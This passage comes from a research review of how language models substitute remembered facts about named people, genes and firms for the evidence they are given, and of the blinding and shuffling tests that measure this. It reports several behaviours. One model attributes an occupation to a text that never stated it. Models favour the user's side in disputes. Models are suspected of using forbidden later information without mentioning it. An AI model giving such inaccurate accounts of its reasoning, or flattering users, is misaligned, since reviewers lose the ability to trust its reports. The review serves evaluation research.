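*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) reports a similar result for real medical papers. Windisch reversed the reported outcome in the abstracts of 250 cancer trials, with as few edits as possible, and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 decide whether each trial had met its main goal. The models followed the altered text 96–99% of the time, even though the title, which was usually unchanged, could identify the trial.

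Adding the paper's original DOI, a code that identifies a publication, lowered this to 95–99%. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was about one percentage point, or two or three trials, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Given only the DOI, the models were right 63–67% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "positive". They may have remembered some trials, but a DOI can also reveal the journal and year, which help with guessing. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials or inventing ones with the same publisher and year, which would separate the two explanations.

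In 2023, GPT-3.5 relied on memory even when the supplied text contradicted it, so newer models are probably better at following contradictory evidence. But these texts stated the contrary evidence clearly, and a table of numbers rarely contradicts a gene's reputation as clearly.

### When the text leaves a gap

When the relevant detail was missing, Claude and Gemini always chose "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often with the real name than with an invented one. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

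The control names show what triggered this. The table uses the singer Sheryl Crow, one of the study's public figures, with made-up control names for illustration:

| Type of name | Illustration | What it shares with the real name | How often Luna gave the remembered occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name | Sheryl Crow | – | 17% |
| Near miss | Sheryl Craw | All but one letter | About 1% |
| Same first name | Sheryl Dalton | First name | 0% |
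| Same surname | Megan Crow | Surname | 0% |
| Invented name | Megan Dalton | Region and gender | 0% |

If Luna had based its labels on the sound or origin of a name, some of the controls should have produced the same labels. When asked directly, Luna matched 79% of the near misses to the right celebrity, but it hardly ever used that association to label the text.

Wang and Song also report that the effect occurred only for people Luna had recognised. That comparison is weak because only 14 people were unrecognised. Even if the usual rate of 17% applied to them, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no remembered labels.

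The effect also depended on how long a person had been in the public eye. It was 30.7 points for people with steady Wikipedia traffic over the year and 7.3 points for those with a single month of high traffic. Total traffic made no clear difference. An analyst testing whether name effects follow fame should therefore consider lasting coverage as well as current popularity.

### Why correct labels can be invalid

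Luna gave 359 specific labels for occupation, age or country that the text didn't support. Of these, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person according to Wikidata, a public database. Luna recalls facts about these people well, and it may have filled gaps mainly where its recall was most reliable. All 67 countries it supplied were correct, but it got only 87% right when asked about the people directly.

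The labels were still wrong, because the task was to record what the text contained. In one case, the text said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, but Luna labelled her an entertainer and explained that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer".

Luna's explanation attributed the occupation to the text, where it did not appear. One could still defend the answer, since many readers would assume that the text was about the singer, and the instructions allowed labels that the text "clearly implies". Claude and Gemini, with the same instructions, never made this inference.

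Checking the labels against a database would make Luna look almost perfect, and human reviewers who recognise the names might approve the same labels. So accuracy can't show that a model used the supplied data. A reviewer has to look for the evidence behind each label, and the test set has to include cases where that evidence is missing.

The same problem affects rankings. The unblinded lists in Cuccarese's cancer study, for example, could have included every approved drug target from memory alone.

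### Effects on ratings

A ranking or rating task usually has no "cannot determine" option, so a name may still influence the output of a model that never fills gaps in labels. Wang and Song tested this by having the models rate applicants' suitability for a leadership role from 1 to 10. Some of the notes on applicants mentioned only hobbies, such as baking bread.

With those notes, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, even though Gemini had supplied no remembered labels. The increase is small, but it is about a quarter of the 1.08 average for applicants with unknown names. Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers repeated the analysis on the 695 people held back for confirmation. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5.

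Names elsewhere in the text can also change the rating. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport raised Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note contained little information and lowered it by 0.25 points when the note was detailed.

### How incentives change the answer

Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly changed how often Luna filled gaps from memory. The threat told the model that experts would check its labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". The bonus rewarded every specific label in place of "cannot determine". The table shows how many percentage points more often Luna gave remembered labels for famous names than for invented ones:

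| Change to the prompt | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Request to work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat of removal | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for specific labels | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder about shared names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the bonus, which openly encouraged unsupported labels, the threat seemed meant to improve the model's work. It probably backfired because the prompt did not define accuracy as agreement with the text. The facts Luna remembered were nearly always true, and 97.6% of its unsupported labels were still true under the threat. None of these sentences had much effect on Claude or Gemini.

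A measured name effect therefore applies only to the wording of the instructions used in the test.

### Masking the name or adding a reminder

Both safeguards eliminated the effect, as the last two rows of the table show. The reminder warned that the person might share a name with a public figure and added, "They are not that figure". With either safeguard, accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99% or higher when the text contained the answer.

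On texts that indicated gender, the reminder lowered the accuracy of Luna's gender labels from 85.9% to 77.7%. Wang and Song attribute this to too much caution, but the share of "cannot determine" answers rose by only 3.2 points, which explains less than half of the drop. Masking the name raised accuracy to 100%, because the model then relied on the pronouns. But masking isn't an option when the task depends on knowing who the person is.

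The researchers also ran each text with and without the name and used the masked answer whenever the two differed. This raised Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. The final answers always match the masked ones, so masking alone would give the same accuracy. Adding the unmasked run shows which cases the name affected, which is also the purpose of epistemic blinding.

### Why a reminder worked and other instructions failed

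The original prompt already included an instruction to use only the text, but that wasn't enough. The reminder added the fact that the person in the text was not the celebrity. This made Luna's memories of the celebrity irrelevant and meant that "cannot determine" could be a correct answer.

In a test of economic forecasting, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the pretend cutoff and 98.0% for those after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, accuracy was 40%, though there were few of these. Masking also often failed to hide which company an earnings call came from.

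In this task, the remembered figure is the correct answer, and the model can't decline to answer. It has to estimate what it would have predicted without that memory. This difference probably explains why the instruction failed, but nobody has tried both kinds of instruction on both tasks with the same model.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) supports this explanation. It tested prompts that told models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event had influenced the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, even though the pandemic moved them to 2021. Models built to reason before answering did better on these indirect questions, at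 about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3.

The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the pretend cutoff in one sentence before answering. On indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 51% to 65%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the share to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

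These rates depend heavily on the questions. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of indirect questions in the 2025 study and 57% in the later one. The later study kept only questions that all the models it tested could answer without a pretend cutoff.

A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model stopped using its memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model could be acting like a worse forecaster. This matters less in annotation, where a reviewer can compare the label with the text, than in forecasting, where nobody knows what the model would have predicted without its memory.

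Swapping dates can reveal effects that a model's explanations leave out. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compares economic forecasts made with real and false dates. The forecasts differed widely for some periods, but a manual review of explanations for two such dates, in November 2008 and May 2021, found almost no direct references to later events. The prompt had forbidden the use of later information, and the researchers suspect that the models used it without mentioning it. Such an instruction may therefore stop a model from mentioning what it remembers but not from using it.

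### Letting the model consult a blinded copy

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, January 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B can predict their own blinded answers. The prompts covered 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Writing each decision for every combination of two genders and four races gave 520 prompts, and another 65 left out both gender and race.

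For each prompt, the researchers calculated the logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no". The table shows how far this value was, on average, from the value for the blinded prompt. On this scale, a distance of 1.34 means the odds differ by a factor of about 3.8.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no added instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
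| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question about what it would decide without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full and blinded versions in one conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction to simulate blindness moved the model's answers further from the truly blinded ones. The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but they also changed individual decisions and often made "yes" more likely overall. Part of the added distance may come from the extra wording, because the blinded prompts had no such instruction. Adding the same instruction to both versions, where possible, would test this.

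The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%, but the blinding was often incomplete. Under that instruction, 78% of Qwen's prompts to its copy and 33% of GPT-4.1's still contained gendered pronouns.

The researchers gave both models a properly blinded answer to test whether they would follow it, and they usually did. Their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than under any other method, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

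The method worked less well against *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user. In 60 disputes, each told from both sides, the models strongly favoured the user's side. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. The blinded copies saw the people only as labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The paper gives Qwen's figures as 94% and 89%, which are inconsistent with the overall rate of 85% it also reports, since the overall rate should fall between them.

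Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The uneven rates show that the user's identity still mattered, but a model could also depart from its blinded copy's answer because the user's argument persuaded it. An analyst can avoid this problem by using the blinded copy's answer directly.

### Training a model without names

Changing the training text can also keep a model from learning most facts about named entities. *Knowledgeless Language Models* compares pairs of models trained on the same text, one with the names intact and the other with codes in their place. In one pair with 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model had 34.7% accuracy on a test of factual recall, compared with 3.9% for the model trained on codes. When the prompt supplied the relevant facts, the model trained on codes was more accurate, at 48.5% compared with 43.2%.

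The models trained on codes also made better use of search results. In one test with Wikipedia search, they gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 21.5% for ordinary models. Shuffling the names in the training text, a large-scale name swap, helped only marginally.

These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers had to train them further on each task. They also need codes in the prompt, so an analyst would still have to blind the data. Their main advantage for blinding is having far fewer facts to recall if the remaining data identify an entity. Running one of these models and its matched ordinary model on the same blinded table could help show how much re-identification affects the ranking, although the two would also differ in how well they handle codes.

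## Varying the evidence as well as the name

Hiding or swapping names leaves the supplied data unchanged, so comparing the original and altered prompts can't show whether the model used the data. If accuracy falls to chance without the names, the model may have neglected good data, or the data may have been worthless. If accuracy stays high, the data may have been enough on their own, or the questions may have been easy to guess.

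Testing both inputs takes four prompts:

| | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| With the name | Unblinded prompt | Name-only prompt |
| Without the name | Blinded prompt | Neither |

Blinding compares the two prompts in the first column. The second column gives the effect of the name when the model has no evidence, and this effect can be very different.

Brilli and Georgila built their audit of life-science benchmarks on this design and added three checks. In the *placebo*, the model gets the right name with evidence about a different entity. The prompt keeps its length and layout, so a change in accuracy is easier to attribute to the content. In the recall probe, the model has to give the recorded answer without any evidence. In the positive control, the prompt includes an extra line that gives the right answer 95% of the time.

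### A clinical test with 286 pairs

Each pair in their clinical test consists of a gene and a disease. A drug programme for that pair had completed Phase II trials, and Claude Opus 5 had to predict whether it had advanced further, as 52.1% had. A dossier on each pair listed genetic evidence, such as the number of reported associations and how common the relevant variants are. The results were as follows:

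| What the model received | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name and dossier | 78.3% | 72.5% |
| Dossier with the name hidden | 53.1% | 63.9% |
| Name without the dossier | 83.6% | 72.2% |
| False identity | 20.2% | 71.1% |

Without the names, Claude did about as well as always giving the more common answer would have. It did better with the names but no dossier than with both.

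The paper reports the false-identity result only in a table about confidence and doesn't explain how the researchers chose the false names. Names picked at random would give about 50% accuracy. The 20.2% score suggests that most of the false names belonged to pairs with the opposite outcome and that Claude answered for the name it saw. If it judged those names as accurately as the real ones, it would be right about the original pairs 21.7% of the time. Its confidence hardly changed, so a user would have had no warning.

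The dossier contained very little good evidence, so these results don't show that Claude preferred names to such evidence. Simple statistical models trained on 17 genetic features were right for 49.5% of the pairs, compared with 52.3% for always choosing the more common outcome. One further field, which recorded whether regulators had classed the programme as treating a rare disease, gave 58.2%. The 25-point name effect was therefore measured on a task where the names were almost the only useful input. The codes also hid what kind of gene and disease each pair involved, which may account for some of the effect.

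### What the recall probe adds

A name can help because the model has learned relevant biology or because it has memorised the programme's outcome. To distinguish these explanations, Brilli and Georgila asked Claude for each pair's highest recorded trial phase and number of drug programmes, and allowed it to answer "unknown". They also tested 32 real but non-clinical pairs and 32 pairs absent from the records. Claude reported recognising 73.4% of the benchmark pairs, 37.5% of the non-clinical ones and 6.3% of the absent ones.

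With the dossier, the model gave a definite answer about the outcome for 238 benchmark pairs and was right for 83.6% of them. Its predictions for the same pairs without the dossier were right 84.9% of the time, and the two sets agreed in 93.7% of cases.

Agreement alone is ambiguous, because a model that finds a drug target plausible might predict success and also "remember" it. Asking for the number of programmes is a better test, because biology doesn't determine how many programmes companies have started. Claude's 218 numerical answers had a rank correlation of 0.654 with the true counts, and the relationship also held among pairs of similar prominence, so Claude had probably learned something close to the records themselves.

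This still doesn't show that the model used the records when it made its predictions. In a planned test, the researchers found no significant link between recognising a pair and predicting it correctly (p = 0.37). A test on outcomes from after the model's knowledge cutoff would be stronger, but all the outcomes came from a single undated snapshot of a 2023 database.

### From recall to use in forecasts

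Gao and colleagues try to take this further step with their recall probe for share prices. They call the combined probability of "up" and "down" the *lookahead propensity*, and they describe a contaminated forecast as

forecast = predictable part + γ × L × surprise

As in the earlier model of a contaminated score, γ is how much the unpredictable part of the outcome leaks into the forecast. The new term, L, is how much of the outcome the model has memorised for that company and date. The lookahead propensity is meant to measure L. If γ is zero, the forecast is uncontaminated even if the model remembers every outcome.

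The first test checks whether the model remembers anything useful. In the half of the cases with the higher propensity, a shift in the recall probe's answer from a certain "unknown" to a certain "up" was associated with a return about 0.31 percentage points higher. The other half showed no significant relationship. The probe contained no news, so this information must have come from training.

In the second test, described earlier, forecasts based on headlines were better where recall was higher. Returns were 0.14 points higher with a good forecast than with a neutral one when the propensity was zero, and 0.30 points higher when it was one. Gao and colleagues treat this difference as evidence that γ is above zero, but they do not estimate its size. The test can therefore detect contamination but not measure how much of a forecast came from memory.

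The forecasts were also useful for headlines from 2024, which the model could not have recalled because they came after its cutoff. For these headlines, the same step was associated with a return 0.44 points higher, about twice the average for the earlier years, though the two periods differ in other ways.

Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, points out that the recall probe and the forecast use different prompts. A model may recall an outcome when asked directly but not use it in a forecast. It may also answer "unknown" when given only a date but recall the outcome when given a headline. One proposed control for heavy news coverage, the alternative explanation raised earlier, is to repeat the analysis with recall probes for the wrong date or company, which should not produce the effect.

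The discussion also describes a case that the test would miss. If a model remembers every outcome perfectly, its forecast equals the outcome, so a forecast one point higher goes with an outcome one point higher. The same is true of a perfectly clean forecast. In general, if V is the variance of the predictable part, U is the variance of the surprise and x = γL, the slope between outcome and forecast is

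slope = (V + xU) / (V + x²U)

With V = U, the slope is 1 when x = 0, rises to about 1.2 when x = 0.4, and returns to 1 when x = 1. A test for steeper slopes can therefore miss the worst contamination. Jingyu He was discussing an earlier version of the paper. The June 2026 version assumes that memory is not perfect and that the slope never falls as the propensity rises.

A more direct test, also from the discussion, combines the recall probe with blinding to check whether revealing the company's name moves the forecast towards the outcome the model recalls. The same idea would work for genes. If naming a gene raises its rank mainly when the model recalls an approved drug against it, memory of the drug is a likely cause of the higher rank.

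*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) benchmarks a model's forecasts against a currency portfolio built entirely from the returns that the model remembers.

### Why deletion is hard to interpret

One way to test the other input, the evidence, is to delete it. In the clinical test, deleting the dossier raised accuracy by about five points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.5). The numbers in the dossier may have distracted Claude, but deletion also made the prompt much shorter and changed its format, and either change could have affected the answer.

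Brilli and Georgila tested two placebos, another pair's dossier and a dossier with scrambled numbers, and accuracy was lower with either of them than with no dossier at all. This is consistent with the idea that any block of numbers does harm, but it does not settle the question. A placebo is informative only when it replaces evidence that is known to help, and the original dossiers contained so little useful information that replacing them exchanged one kind of noise for another.

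In the positive control, accuracy rose to 96.2% when the supplied line was right 95% of the time, and was 47.9% when the line had no relation to the outcome. Claude followed the line in at least 99% of cases either way, with similar confidence. The setup can therefore detect Claude's use of a single clear statement, but this is an easier test than a gene table, which usually contains weak evidence spread over dozens of numbers. The setup might still miss the use of such evidence. A more suitable positive control would plant a moderately useful pattern across several columns.

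*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test that replaces the real evidence with neutral passages, which are a better substitute than a blank space. The passages are within 10% of the length of the real evidence and contain neither the right answer nor the candidate answer under test. The study combines four kinds of evidence with four versions of a hint and keeps the passages in the same order for every version, so that the evidence and the hint don't interfere with each other.

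*Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) creates a placebo by taking the documents available 28 days earlier and moving their dates forward. The text stays realistic but no longer matches the prices the model has to forecast.

### Shuffling the data under the real names

A stronger version of the placebo moves each entity's data to another entity in the same list. Memory and data then support different answers, so the ranking shows whether the model relied on memory or the data.

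Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026), in *V2G*, ran this test on a problem in genetics. Studies often link a trait to a region of DNA that contains several genes, and researchers then have to work out which gene is responsible. For each candidate, the prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a combined evidence score and three yes-or-no indicators, with the highest-scoring gene first. The main results cover 135 regions:

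| Method | Right gene ranked first |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the gene with the highest score | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with names and evidence | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with names only, in shuffled order | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with each name moved to another gene's evidence | 28.4% |

The model's corrections to the scores probably came from memory, because in every region where a run with the full prompt corrected the scores, the matching names-only run also chose the right gene. The second row alone would suggest instead that the model had combined the evidence intelligently, since it improved on the scores in 11 regions and did worse in none.

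In the shuffled test, across all 296 regions in the study, GPT-5.2 chose the gene named on the top row 78–80% of the time, even though that row's evidence belonged to another gene. It chose that other gene only 5–8% of the time. So although the model could name most of the right genes from memory, it usually followed the score when its memory and the score disagreed.

In 114 regions, the researchers' software had failed to find the right gene, so they added it to the list with a placeholder score. GPT-5.2 picked that gene 59.4% of the time when given only names but 7.6% of the time when given the full prompt, because the evidence overrode its correct memories.

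The model also kept the top candidate 84–87% of the time when nothing had been shuffled, so contradictory data is unlikely to explain its behavior. Position alone is an unlikely explanation too, because when the prompt gave only names and no scores, the model picked the first gene about as often as chance would predict.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The names-only prompt's advantage over the full prompt was at most barely significant in the 135 regions (p = 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the run), though it was clearer in a larger set of 182. The general instructions also differed between some prompts, and the main runs were done four months before the others. Baichoo and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not form a full crossed design, and they never hid the names while keeping the evidence.

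Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, reached the opposite conclusion about trading agents. They altered the prices, news and financial indicators for ten famous stocks, including Apple and Nvidia, and checked whether five agents built on GPT-4o changed their predictions. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, which the researchers interpret as the agents reciting memorised patterns.

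That inference needs a baseline, because an agent that always predicted a rise would keep all its predictions without remembering anything, and some of the alterations may have been too small to justify a different answer. Making the same alterations with the company names hidden would show how much the agent's tendency to keep its predictions depends on the names. Li and colleagues did show that memories were available, since GPT-4o and two other models averaged 85% to 93% on four types of question about price movements in the same period.

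*Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) applies 48 such manipulations to tables, including moving the target row and removing features, alone and in combination. Using several kinds of change makes a result less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

### When the evidence is sufficient

Because the clinical dossier contained so little, Brilli and Georgila also tested published tasks on which the model scored well above chance:

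| Task | Questions | What the prompt supplies | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence questions | 21 | The sequences themselves | 95.2% | 100% |
| Database questions | 35 | A key for looking up the record | 62.9% | 17.1% |
| Finding a gene from a laboratory screen | 50 | A description of the research | 66.0% | 12.0% |
| Finding the gene behind a trait | 147 | A name and a list of candidates | 74.2% | 8.2% |

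On the last task, the model lost its entire margin over guessing, and a smaller Claude model lost almost as much. But the prompt gave the model no evidence to use in place of the name, so this drop doesn't show whether it neglects evidence. Hiding a database key has a similar problem, since it removes part of the question. On the sequence task, only one answer changed, and it improved, but 21 questions are too few to show that names never matter there.

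A better test would vary the amount of evidence within one task. The researchers did this with 96 questions from LitQA2, a benchmark about findings in scientific papers. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. They removed a growing share of its words but never removed the names of entities:

| Words removed | With names | Without names | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 points |
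| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 |

The name effect grew as the model received less evidence, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). With the full passage, changing the names changed no answers, which limits the true effect there to about three points. In the third row, the effect was already clear and both scores were well below the maximum, which helps address the concern that scores near 100% left no room for a name effect.

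The last row needs careful interpretation because the passage with "100% removed" still named the genes or proteins it mentioned. If one of these was the answer, the names were evidence as well as a cue for memory. The 13.5 points are also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 24.2.

### Why the name has no fixed share

The first and last rows of that table cover all four combinations of name and evidence. Accuracy was 39.6% with neither the name nor the passage and 99.0% with both, a gain of 59.4 points. How much of this gain came from the name?

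The name's share of the total gain depends on whether the name or the passage is added first. From a baseline with neither, adding the name gains 13.5 points and then adding the passage gains another 45.9, so the name accounts for 23% of the total. If the passage is added first, it gains all 59.4 points and the name adds nothing.

The Shapley method, which the section on lost meaning applied to credit-rating forecasts, averages over both orders:

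name = ½ × (13.5 + 0) = 6.75 points

evidence = ½ × (45.9 + 59.4) = 52.65 points

As proportions of correct answers, these are about 0.068 and 0.527. They add up to the total gain, and the name's share is 11%.

The 11% is the result of a convention rather than a measurement. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, note that Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a certain set of rules. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and an input that never changes anything gets zero. These rules are reasonable for dividing a profit fairly, but the model received the name and passage together, and nothing inside it corresponds to averaging over the two orders in which they could have arrived.

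The name's share also depends on the scale. It falls from 11% to about 5% on the log-odds scale, where going from 90% to 99% counts as a larger step than going from 50% to 59%. Neither scale is the correct one. Replacing the names with unfamiliar ones instead of codes, or the passage with a neutral one instead of blanks, could also change the share.

In the clinical test, the shares stop making sense. The researchers report no result with both inputs missing, but if it were 52.1%, the score for always giving the more common answer, the total gain would be 26.2 points. The name would contribute 28.35 points and the dossier −2.15, so memory would account for 108% of the gain.

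Zhang and colleagues split a model's written explanation for a forecast into individual claims, then show the model different subsets of them to see how each claim changes the forecast. They then calculate what share of this influence comes from claims that nobody could have known at the time. For Qwen3.5-35B, the share was 5.2% on questions whose outcomes could have been in its training data and 0.6% on questions resolved after its cutoff.

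The second figure acts as a negative control, so the method seems to detect remembered outcomes. But the 5.2% is a share of the influence of the written claims only. If a memory shaped the forecast but the model didn't mention it, the calculation excludes it.

Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, researchers must also choose whether to reuse stored answers or ask again. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), reusing answers ensures that the Shapley rules hold, but it makes the model look more consistent than it is. Asking again each time gives more stable averages, but the shares may no longer add up to the total.

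A memory share can have a clearer meaning when researchers specify a model of what would have happened without memory. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) estimates "calibrated memory shares" for forecasts of stock returns from how the forecasts' components changed across a knowledge cutoff. The estimates depend on how those components would have changed without a cutoff, which the study checks by splitting the data at earlier dates. One of the two declines it compares was larger across the real cutoff than at any earlier split, and the other was larger than at all but one. Epistemic blinding does not include such a comparison.

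### What a name effect can mean

The order problem affects how to interpret a name effect of zero, such as the one in LitQA2 with the full passage. Memory and evidence may lead to the same answer, as with solubility in the chemistry tests. The model may also have no relevant memory, or have one and not use it. The name-only prompt helps to separate these explanations. If the model does no better than chance with just the name, it probably had little useful memory. If it does well, the name and the evidence may be interchangeable.

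A model's memory can also hide the effect of removing evidence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) studies methods that score each passage in a prompt by how much the answer depends on it. A passage that supports the answer can score near zero because the model already knows the fact. The researchers trained models on some of the passages and compared the scores before and after training. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings of passages had a rank-biased overlap of 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The passages were as relevant as before, but the model could now answer without some of them.

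Tests that change dates have the same limitation. None of the models in *Fake Date Tests* passed, but the paper warns that passing would not have proved that a model was unbiased.

For a single answer, the difficulty is even greater. Consider two questions that a model answers correctly when it has both the name and the evidence:

| What the model receives | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
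| Neither | Wrong | Wrong |
| Name only | Right | Wrong |
| Evidence only | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Right | Right |

The model can answer question A from either the name or the data. It needs both for question B, perhaps because it has to combine a fact about the gene with a number from the table. The Shapley method gives the name exactly half the credit in each case, even though the two situations are opposite. Blinding shows no name effect on A and a full one on B, but it doesn't show that the model could have answered A from memory alone.

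Looking inside the model may eventually help. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses classifiers to label each answer as coming from memory or from the supplied text. When either source was enough to produce the answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of the answers to the text. This fits the finding that GPT-5.2 usually followed the supplied scores. But the classifiers' labels can't be checked in these cases, because both sources lead to the same answer.

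The two prompts therefore cannot measure how much of an output came from the data and how much from memory, which is Cuccarese's goal. They measure how much hiding the names changes the output for a particular table. For a gene ranking, an analyst could report that hiding the names replaced three of the top 20 genes beyond the noise floor, and add how closely a ranking from names alone matched the unblinded list. Replacing three of the 20 genes would not mean that 15% of the ranking came from memory.
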